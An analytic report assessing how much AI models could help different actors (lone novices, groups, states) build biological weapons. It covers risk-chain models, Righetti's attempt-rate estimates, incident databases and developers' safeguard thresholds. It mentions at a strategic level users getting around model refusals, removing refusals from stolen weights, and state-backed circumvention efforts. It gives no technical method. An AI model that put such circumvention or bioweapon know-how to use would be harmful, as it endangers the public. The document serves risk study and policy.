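In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni imagines an angry loner with a high-school education using a model with no safeguards. He concedes that the model could help with handling, growing and storing a pathogen, but thinks it would do little to help with getting the right strain or dispersing the product. He thinks warnings about AI usually leave out these two steps. The loner would also have to avoid poisoning himself and keep quiet for months, and Mauroni asks why he would not simply buy a rifle instead.

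He thinks states do not need a chatbot either, because those with biological weapons programmes could do well enough with agents known for decades. He challenges anyone worried about terrorists to name an existing group with such ambitions.

Aum's failure with anthrax fits this argument well. Endo could have learned from a model that his strain was harmless, but the model could not have supplied another strain or fixed the cult's management problems.

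However, Mauroni makes his argument easier by imagining a loner. Karnofsky's tripwire concerns a college graduate with some money, and Amodei is thinking of someone with a science degree. Both expect a model to do more than supply facts. Amodei compares it to technical support, which helps a customer find out what went wrong and stays with him for as long as the problem lasts. Mauroni mostly treats AI as a quicker way to search research papers. His objection about strains and dispersal would still hold, since even sustained advice cannot provide a missing material.

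The argument is also weaker for groups than for lone actors. Islamic State had laboratories, money and the will to use chemical weapons. If it settled for simple ones because its staff could not make more advanced ones, a lack of expertise did hold it back.

### Sandberg and Nelson's risk chain

In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Nelson and the philosopher Anders Sandberg ask whether biohackers, disgruntled postdocs or bad governments pose the greatest danger. Their model puts many weak actors and a few strong ones on the same scale. An actor starts with the intention to cause a biological event and must then complete *N* steps, and a failure at any step ends the attempt.

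The model gives each actor a level of power, which roughly means resources and ability. An actor's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve: it is close to zero for very weak actors, rises steeply in the middle and levels off near one for the strongest. The number of actors at each level follows a power law, so weak actors vastly outnumber strong ones. If the steps are independent, an actor who passes each one with probability *p* completes the chain with probability *p* multiplied by itself *N* times:

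*expected successes in a class = number of actors × pᴺ*

When a task has many steps, even a modest weakness greatly reduces an actor's chance of success. *Who Should We Fear More* finds that if a biological event happened, the culprit would probably be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits. If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits an actor most.

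The order can change quickly, as an invented example with three classes of actor shows. Suppose there are 10 states, each with a 0.95 probability of passing each step, 100 groups with a probability of 0.7, and 10,000 individuals with a probability of 0.4.

| Class | Number | Chance per step | Expected successes, ten steps | Expected successes, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 10 | 0.95 | 6.0 | 7.7 |
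| Groups | 100 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 16.8 |
| Individuals | 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 102 |

With five steps, the individuals account for four-fifths of all successes. With eight, the three classes are almost equal, at 6.6 expected successes for the states, 5.8 for the groups and 6.6 for the individuals. With ten, the states account for about three-fifths of all successes.

AI could shorten the chain by making some steps so easy that anyone can pass them. If it removed five of the ten steps, the chance of success would rise by 17.5 percentage points for each state, 14 for each group and only 1 for each individual. States would still gain the most by this report's measure of uplift. But the 10,000 individuals together would add about 100 expected successes, compared with fewer than two for the ten states. Hersman and Nelson can therefore be right that AI helps capable actors a great deal even if Amodei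 is right that most of the extra danger comes from less capable ones.

The example depends on several assumptions, and all of them are doubtful.

This calculation treats the steps as equally hard. Suppose instead that one of the five remaining steps requires a material that only one individual in 10,000 can get. The individuals' expected successes then fall from 102 to about 0.03. Even if AI made the other four steps certain, they could expect only one success. This example illustrates Mauroni's argument. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, goes further, claiming that one step is so much harder than the rest that only highly resourced actors who set out to do harm could produce a biological agent with global consequences. If he is right, the number of weak actors hardly matters for the worst events. His argument does not cover a more limited attack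 like Aum's.

The three-class version also treats the steps as independent and everyone in a class as identical. But an able person tends to do well at every step, and a bad manager tends to spoil all of them. If 100 of the 10,000 individuals passed each step with probability 0.9, the class average would rise only from 0.4 to 0.405, but the expected number who complete all ten steps would rise from about 1 to about 36. So a few people like Tsuchiya can matter more than thousands of ordinary novices. Sandberg and Nelson's model allows for this because power varies within its population.

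Finally, the example assumes that everyone tries. With five steps, the individuals would fall behind the states again if every state tried but fewer than about 8% of the individuals did. AI might also change who tries. The method for estimating cyberattack risk in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* therefore counts attackers separately from the attempts each one makes. The same separation would help here, because an AI that leads new people to try calls for a different response from one that lets an existing group try more often.

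Like the sum over types of actor near the start of this report, the table counts every success equally, so it cannot rank the classes by harm.

### What the developers' thresholds measure

AI companies have had to decide which of these actors to prepare for. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from late 2023, included High and Critical levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the wording Karnofsky quotes, a model reached the High level if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or gave meaningfully better help creating a threat to someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course. It reached the Critical level if it enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, helped anyone at all to create a known one, or could carry out the whole process without a human once connected to the right equipment.

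Both levels therefore mixed novices with experts. OpenAI's April 2025 revision separated them more cleanly. The High level now covers models that could help novices with basic relevant training make known biological or chemical threats. The Critical level covers models that could help experts develop highly dangerous new ones, or that could do the work without people. According to *How to solve AI biosecurity*, OpenAI judged that month that its models were approaching the High level.

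Anthropic has a similar pair of thresholds. CB-1 covers making non-novel chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. These definitions don't depend on who the user is, but the type of weapon is a rough guide to who gains more. A state with experienced weapons scientists can already make non-novel weapons, so help with those matters most to actors who lack such scientists. A novel weapon would be useful mainly to a programme with serious staff and laboratories.

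That rough guide became less reliable in June 2026. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 and judged that it had not crossed CB-2, but said the CB-2 judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". So a model can significantly help a strong actor before it crosses the threshold that seems to be meant for such actors.

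The reason may be that many well-resourced actors want existing weapons. Aum had money, premises and scientists, and it wanted anthrax and sarin. A group can also be rich but have a biologist with the wrong expertise, and a single threshold for novel weapons would miss it. Anthropic's statement is also a judgement of its own product, and it concerns help that the public version is supposed to refuse.

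Anthropic says Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, reported that the company no longer considered its existing safeguards against bioweapons questions sufficient, because well-resourced actors might seek help with "highly risky biological research". Anthropic responded by putting stricter limits on Fable, the version for general use. Many biology and chemistry requests to Fable 5 would go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Anthropic admitted in its announcement that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests.

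The arrangement continued on 1 September 2026 with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) again describes as one model in two forms with different levels of safeguards. The general version cannot perform certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The main change since 2025 is that Anthropic, which was first concerned about people with a general science degree, now also restricts research-level biology.

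### How strong the safeguards must be, and against whom

If Amodei is right about where most of the danger lies, safeguards have to work against a very large number of people, most of whom are not very skilled. Training models to refuse dangerous requests helps, but users have found ways around the refusals. Anthropic has added classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous answers, which Amodei says account for close to 5% of the total cost of running some models. Under Karnofsky's version of the commitment, a determined user should reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and a terrorist should be highly unlikely to get hold of the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights can run the model and remove its refusals.

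One weak company could undo much of this work. A novice needs only one capable model without safeguards, and does not care whose it is. Amodei worries that companies will drop their classifiers to save money and expects that governments may have to require them. (He runs a company that already pays for them, so a requirement would also remove a competitor's cost advantage. Karnofsky, for his part, disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

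If states and organised groups are also a serious concern, the safeguards have to be much stronger. Karnofsky says they might have to withstand concerted, state-backed attempts to get round a model's refusals or steal its weights. A government can keep a team on the problem for a year, long after a lone individual might have given up. A rich group might also find it easier to hire a programmer than a bacteriologist, because programming skills are common and the recruiter need not mention weapons at first.

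Hersman and Nelson also want partnerships in which security-cleared staff from governments and AI companies work together. Governments have secret intelligence about who is trying to make weapons, and companies have data on suspicious users, but neither can see the other's information. Mauroni doubts that such partnerships will ever happen. They would be much more useful against an actor whom an intelligence agency already suspects than against an unknown loner.

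Mauroni would rather spend the money on laboratory security and on intelligence about the few actors who might really attempt such a weapon. Montague also favours intelligence work, since a programme large enough to worry him should be easy to detect. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley prefers export controls and inspections that disrupt a programme's work. On their view, model safeguards need only be light enough not to hinder honest scientists.

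Better controls on materials would help regardless of who is right about AI. Karnofsky and Amodei both accept that screening orders for synthetic DNA could make the model's advice less dangerous, although Amodei thinks screening should complement safeguards on the model, not replace them. In the five-step example, a single very hard step cut the individuals' expected successes by more than 99.9%. Such a step would hinder a state less, because a state may have its own suppliers.

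Scientists with the wrong specialism may be the hardest users for AI companies to stop. A food microbiologist who asks about an unfamiliar bacterium looks like thousands of honest colleagues, whereas an untrained loner who asks how to grow a dangerous microbe looks odd, and a state's best experts may not need to ask. Companies can check who their customers are and give trusted laboratories fuller access, but Rauf Ahmad might well have passed such a check, because he worked for a government research council when al-Zawahiri recruited him.

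## How many people want such a weapon and lack the expertise

A chatbot that taught virology well could make many people more capable, and nearly all of them would use what they learned to pass exams or do their jobs. The danger depends on how many people AI could make capable of producing a weapon and how many of those people would try. Statistics on university degrees give a rough idea of the first number, but nobody has good statistics on the second.

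Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, has tried to combine the two in unusual detail. His model covers only lone actors who try to start an epidemic with a virus, and he defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. The model excludes toxins, anthrax, chemical weapons and groups of more than five people.

### Three classes of people

Righetti started with the number of people who earn each kind of degree in the United States in a year. He multiplied it by the number of graduating classes still of working age, removed people who could not afford the equipment, and scaled the result up to the whole world. He got about 150,000 people with PhDs in laboratory biology (plausibly 40,000 to 400,000), 20 million with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (10 to 40 million), and 200 million others (100 to 400 million). Most of them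 could afford a laboratory but could not afford to pay an expert.

For each class he then estimated what share could do the laboratory work, what share of those would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, and how many would try in a given year. He counted people as trying if they spent at least a month working towards causing an epidemic.

*attacks per year = people × share able to do the laboratory work × share who overcome the other obstacles × attempts per person per year*

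In his main AI scenario, he supposes that a trial finds AI raises the share of science graduates who can do the laboratory work by ten percentage points, from 1% to 11%. He assumes the share also rises from 20% to 40% among PhDs and from 0.1% to 1% among everyone else. (The Boston trial of mid-2025 models, which used easier tasks, found a difference of −1.4 points.) The scenario also includes better attack plans, but he leaves the second share unchanged, at 67% for PhDs and 33% for the rest, because the newly capable people would be less able on average than those who could manage without help.

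| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | 220 million |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 | |
| Able to succeed today | 20,000 | 66,000 | 66,000 | 152,000 |
| Able to succeed with AI | 40,000 | 726,000 | 660,000 | 1.4 million |
| Attacks per 100 years, today | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.9 |
| Attacks per 100 years, with AI | 1.2 | 4.4 | 1.3 | 6.9 |
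| The same, if AI does not change who tries | 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 4.0 |

In the first three rows of estimates in the table, AI makes more than a million extra people capable, far more than the number who would try. If intent is independent of ability, the attempt rates apply to everyone in a class and not only to those who could succeed. About 2.6 people without a relevant PhD would then try each year worldwide (0.6 science graduates and 2 others), and those with one would add one attempt every 22 years.

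Few people are in both groups, so attacks are rarer than attempts. Attacks rise from 0.9 to 6.9 per century, or about one every 15 years. People without a relevant PhD account for about nine tenths of the increase.

Nearly half of that increase comes from an assumption about motivation, not skill. In the AI scenario, Righetti also doubles the attempt rates of science graduates and others, but not PhDs, reasoning that more people will try something once they know it might work. Without the doubling, attacks rise only to 4.0 per hundred years, and the share of the increase that comes from people without PhDs falls to about four fifths.

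The estimated share of added attacks by people without a relevant PhD is more robust than the totals. AI adds about 1.25 million capable people without a relevant PhD and 20,000 with one, so the PhDs would account for half of the added attacks only if they were about sixty times as likely to try as everyone else. Righetti assumes they are ten times as likely as science graduates and thirty times as likely as the others, partly because they know the option exists and are more likely to succeed. His main example is Bruce Ivins, if he was guilty.

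Dario Amodei, by contrast, expects people with the skill to be less inclined than others to use it. If the PhDs tried only as often as science graduates, people without PhDs would account for almost all the increase.

### Why the published figures look different

Righetti's main result is that AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. The table above covers only the steps up to an attack. He gives a released virus about a 20% chance of causing an epidemic, and multiplying the table's totals by that gives 0.17% and 1.4% a year. These figures probably differ from his because his come from simulations that drew values at random from wide, lopsided ranges, while the table multiplies his central estimates. His simulations also give fewer capable people than the table does, 89,000 today and 981,000 with AI.

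Some of the differences are mistakes. One row of his summary table gives the share who would get through, but is labelled as the share who "would still be caught or stopped". As labelled, it would make a trained biologist twice as likely to be stopped as a novice. The figure for people without a PhD is also 33% in that table but 26% in others. This discrepancy hardly matters, because with 26%, attacks would rise from 0.8 to 5.7 per hundred years.

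A discrepancy in the attempt rates matters much more. The main table gives science graduates a rate of 0.03 per million a year, or one in 33 million. The estimate in an appendix on the same question is one person in a billion a year, which is thirty times lower. The appendix's range, from one in 50 million to one in 5 billion, does not include the main table's rate.

### Where the attempt rates come from

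Nobody has observed enough attempts to calculate a rate directly, so Righetti compared them with other rare acts that people have counted. He also used a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments), summarised in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. His estimates use different units, so the next table converts them all into the number of attempts that the world's 20 million science graduates would make in a century.

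| Basis for the estimate | Attempts per century |
|---|---|
| Extremist beliefs, and how often believers turn violent | About 1 |
| Best guess in the appendix | 2 |
| Plots to assassinate an American president | 5 |
| Recorded attempts by individuals to get biological agents | 20 |
| Main table, without AI | 60 |
| Main table, with AI | 120 |
| Median answer in the survey | 200 |

Righetti's estimate, the lowest, is clever but depends on uncertain assumptions. He uses surveys and the sizes of online communities to guess that about 450,000 Americans hold beliefs that could justify starting an epidemic, such as hatred of humanity or a wish to see industrial society collapse. He then assumes that they act on those beliefs about as often as other extremists do. He treats the result as a lower bound because it leaves out people with no ideology, but admits that many people in these online groups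 are joking.

He thought some of the highest survey answers were absurd. Two respondents implied that one biologist in a thousand, or 150 people, would spend a month on such a weapon in 2026. Even the median answer for PhDs, about one in 100,000, is hard to believe, because combined with his estimates of their ability, it would mean a successful attack by a biologist every five years without AI's help, and no terrorist is known to have carried out an attack with a virus that spreads from person to person.

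The survey still matters because its median answers imply that PhDs are about a hundred times as likely to try as science graduates. If so, PhDs would carry out the larger share of the added attacks. This result is the most direct challenge to the idea that AI is dangerous mainly in the hands of novices, but it rests on respondents' guesses about people they have never met.

The rate in the main table still looks high for the present day. One of the comparisons behind it appears to contain an error. In the appendix, Righetti counts 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War and calculates a rate of one per 400 million adults a year, but the main text gives the rate as 32 per 400 million, 32 times as high. He also says that epidemic terrorism should be more than ten times rarer than mass shootings. Americans commit public mass shootings at a rate of about one per 66 million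 adults a year, yet his main table has science graduates working on an epidemic weapon at twice that rate.

An attempt that ends after a month requires much less than a completed shooting, so the comparison is less damning than it sounds. But if his appendix is right and the lower rate applies to everyone without a PhD, there would be about one attempt every four or five years instead of 2.6 a year.

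### What the incident records contain

The largest public record of such plots comes from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. Its *Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear Data Suite* describes a database of 593 events between 1990 and 2024 involving terrorists and other violent groups or individuals outside governments. *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman, 2019) introduced an earlier version with 517 events up to 2017. The difference is 76 events, or about 11 a year from 2018 to 2024, compared with about 18 a year before. Researchers revise such databases and add cases late, so the fall may not be real, but there is no sign of a surge.

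Righetti found 581 attempts to obtain a weapon in the version he used, of which 263 succeeded. Individuals made 82 of the attempts, and 48 of those involved biological agents. Ten of the 48 succeeded. Most of the 48 involved toxins such as ricin, which cannot spread from person to person. The 13 that did not involve toxins took place between 1993 and 2024.

Those 13 cases are far fewer than the figure of 2.6 attempts a year implies. Over the same 32 years, that rate would have produced about 83 attempts by people without a relevant PhD, all aimed at the hardest kind of biological weapon. Either most attempts never reach the public record, or people who lack the ability seldom try. If the second explanation is right, intent depends on ability after all, and the number of attempts today understates how many people would try if they thought they could succeed.

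Older counts are lower still. According to Righetti, Carus found 14 cases in the twentieth century of terrorists who were interested in a biological weapon, and in eight of them the terrorists acquired one. Righetti also used research by Rose Hadshar, who looked for past actors who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if biology had made it feasible. She found one strong candidate since 1970, Aum Shinrikyo, and six possible ones, including al-Qaeda and Islamic State. Her list consists of organisations, so it is an odd basis for estimating how often individuals try. The model excludes Aum by definition.

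Nobody recorded the education of about half of the lone individuals who sought biological agents. At least half of the rest had an undergraduate education or more. Righetti's main text describes this latter group as having science degrees, which is a stronger claim than the one in his appendix. Graduates may also be overrepresented among the cases with recorded education, because reporters are more likely to mention a suspect's education if he has a degree, as they did with the doctor arrested in Gujarat.

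A START study reported by Maryland Today offers more direct evidence on whether ability and intent go together. Guarrieri and Meisel compared violent extremists in the United States with people who had pursued chemical or biological weapons, and found no evidence that education affected the choice to pursue them. This gives some support to treating intent as independent of education. But the researchers called the study exploratory, and a comparison among extremists cannot show whether educated people are less likely to become extremists, which is closer to Amodei's claim.

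The databases' scope is also limited. According to START's *Violent Non-State Actor CBRN Data Portal* (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), they cover ideologically motivated events and rely on open sources. START keeps a separate database of criminal cases. The term "ideological violence" doesn't easily describe an attack by a scientist who wanted to rescue his vaccine programme, as prosecutors alleged of Ivins, or by a man who wants to kill people for no reason he can explain.

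### What reviewers and forecasters thought

In March and April 2025, Righetti paid six experts and five superforecasters to review his model and enter their own estimates. The experts included Kathleen Vogel, who has long questioned how easily bioweapons knowledge spreads, and Gary Ackerman of the incident database. The reviewers' combined median for the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.6%, a little below his figures. The superforecasters put the attempt rate of science graduates about three times higher than he did.

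This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasoning, which would have pulled their answers towards his. Even so, some of the eleven gave ranges for the same quantity that did not overlap, and the averages hide this disagreement. They also thought that AI would make about 350,000 people capable in total, far fewer than his estimate of 981,000.

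The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed more people, none of whom had seen his estimates. They estimated a broader risk, that of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

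By their own account, the experts should then have raised their estimate to about 1.5%, but a second survey suggests that forecasters didn't. In its later study of the Boston trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters, many of them biosecurity experts or virologists, almost the same question about 2028. Their median was again 0.3%. They may not have been the same people, and some may not have known about o3. But it seems likely that people give a test result more weight when they imagine it than after it has happened.

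Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning that the Boston trial had found no clear uplift, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. Before the results, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference. The estimates were much closer together afterwards, partly because the forecasters had seen each other's answers.

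These forecasters expected risk to rise less than proportionally with laboratory skill. They put the risk at 1.3% if half of the novices in a future trial, rather than 5%, completed the core tasks. That tenfold rise in success would bring roughly a fourfold rise in risk. In Righetti's model, an elevenfold rise in success among science graduates, with smaller effects elsewhere, brings a sevenfold rise in risk. Part of the difference arises because the forecasters' question also covered accidental releases, which a novice's new skill would affect much less than deliberate attacks.

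### Plots that nobody hears about, and plots that people give up

Many plots end before they become public. American state and local police have no general duty to report ideological crimes they prevent, and prosecutors may prefer to keep a case quiet. Righetti gives the example of ricin, for which the public record contains about eight American incidents this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year intend to use it, at least thirty times the public rate.

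If the same were true of the 13 recorded cases that did not involve toxins, the real number would be about 12 a year, well above the model's 2.6. But ricin attracts people because it is well known and looks easy, and neither is true of an engineered virus. The specialists' figure is also a private impression. Governments with access to police and intelligence files could reduce this uncertainty considerably, but outsiders mostly cannot.

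Counting everyone who puts in a month of work, on the other hand, includes too many people, since most would soon give up. Righetti estimates that 32% of those who last a month would still be working after three months, 16% after six, 8% after a year and 4% after two. At 2.6 attempts a year, about one person every five years would keep going for twelve months. The surveyed experts and superforecasters expected only about 5% to last a year.

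He based the curve on past terrorist plots and checked it against how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. That is less silly than it sounds, because there is so little evidence about the real thing, but someone prepared to kill thousands of people may not be much like someone trying to lose weight. (His estimates of laboratory success already allow for people giving up, so nobody should apply the curve again to the attack figures in the first table.)

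Because people tend to give up early, a model could raise the success rate of a whole class of people only by helping them succeed within three to six months, or by giving them enough early progress to keep them going. A model that helped only the most determined would affect very few people, and a determined science graduate can always spend the years it takes to get a PhD. People with models in the Boston trial did finish growing cells sooner, but no trial has tested whether such small successes make anyone more persistent.

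### Whether an easier weapon would attract new users

Righetti's doubling of the attempt rates is a placeholder, because nobody has directly studied how AI would change them. If AI made people without PhDs ten times as likely to try, rather than twice as likely, his other assumptions would give about 30 attacks per century.

Transformer asks, much as Mauroni did, whether the average American mass shooter, a man in his mid-thirties with no special expertise or resources, would choose a biological weapon over bullets if he had the chance. There are good reasons to think he would not. Research cited by Righetti finds that lone actors usually prefer simple plots. Most terrorists want attention or a political result more than they want to kill as many people as possible, and an epidemic would kill their own supporters too.

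A lone actor, however, has fewer supporters to worry about. A few people in doomsday movements and the violent fringe of environmentalism have openly welcomed the idea of a disease that would reduce the human population, and some extremists have begun to experiment with AI. The weapon's novelty could also attract someone who wants to shock. Such people could matter even if they are rare, because adding just three worldwide to a model with an estimate of 2.6 attempts a year would roughly double its total.

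Terrorist methods also spread in waves. Jihadist attacks in Western countries rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, and people with no link to any group carried out about half of them. One widely reported AI-assisted attack might raise the rate of attempts more than any improvement in the models. But the COVID-19 pandemic showed the world what a virus can do, and it does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State noticeably more interested in biological weapons. It is harder to know whether it gave individuals ideas.

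Given all this, a doubling and no change are both defensible estimates. The people who try to get such a weapon today are a poor guide, because they include few of those who want one but currently think getting it is impossible.

### Groups and states

Righetti's model covers only individuals, who made 82 of the 581 attempts in his version of the incident database. Groups and unidentified attackers made the rest, so the model leaves out most of the recorded activity. To defend this choice, he cites a 2024 assessment by Rose and colleagues, who estimated that novices had at most a 5% chance of success with a pandemic virus, and groups with some relevant PhDs a 40–50% chance.

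The history of such groups suggests that 40–50% is too high. Aum spent an estimated $60 million in today's money on chemical and biological weapons, yet its biological programme failed. Al-Qaeda's biological programme is not known to have produced a weapon. Neither group was trying to make a virus, which would have been harder. If groups like these start with a much lower chance of success, AI could help them more than the model's scope implies.

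These groups are also rare, with Hadshar's seven candidates over 54 years averaging about one every eight years. If AI raised such a group's chance of success by 15 percentage points (an invented figure), it would add about two successes per century. The model adds three to six per century for lone actors, or far fewer if the appendix's attempt rate is right, so the two contributions could easily be of similar size. The groups that found scientists are the ones that left records, so an unknown number of others may have wanted such a weapon, failed to find anyone and turned to explosives.

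Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for states. NTI's count of past biological weapons programmes shows that governments commonly wanted such weapons in the past, but many of them had capable scientists of their own. Spending is a poor guide to which states lacked expertise. Righetti cites estimates that South Africa spent about $30 million on biological weapons, Iraq $80 million and the Soviet Union $35 billion, yet the Soviet programme still had delays at Stepnogorsk.

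These actors are too rare for a rate per million people to be meaningful. Libya in the 1990s wanted nuclear weapons and had the money, but could not staff the programme. It is hard to name many other governments of that period in quite the same position. One leader's decision can change the number of such governments, as Gaddafi's did when he gave up the programme.
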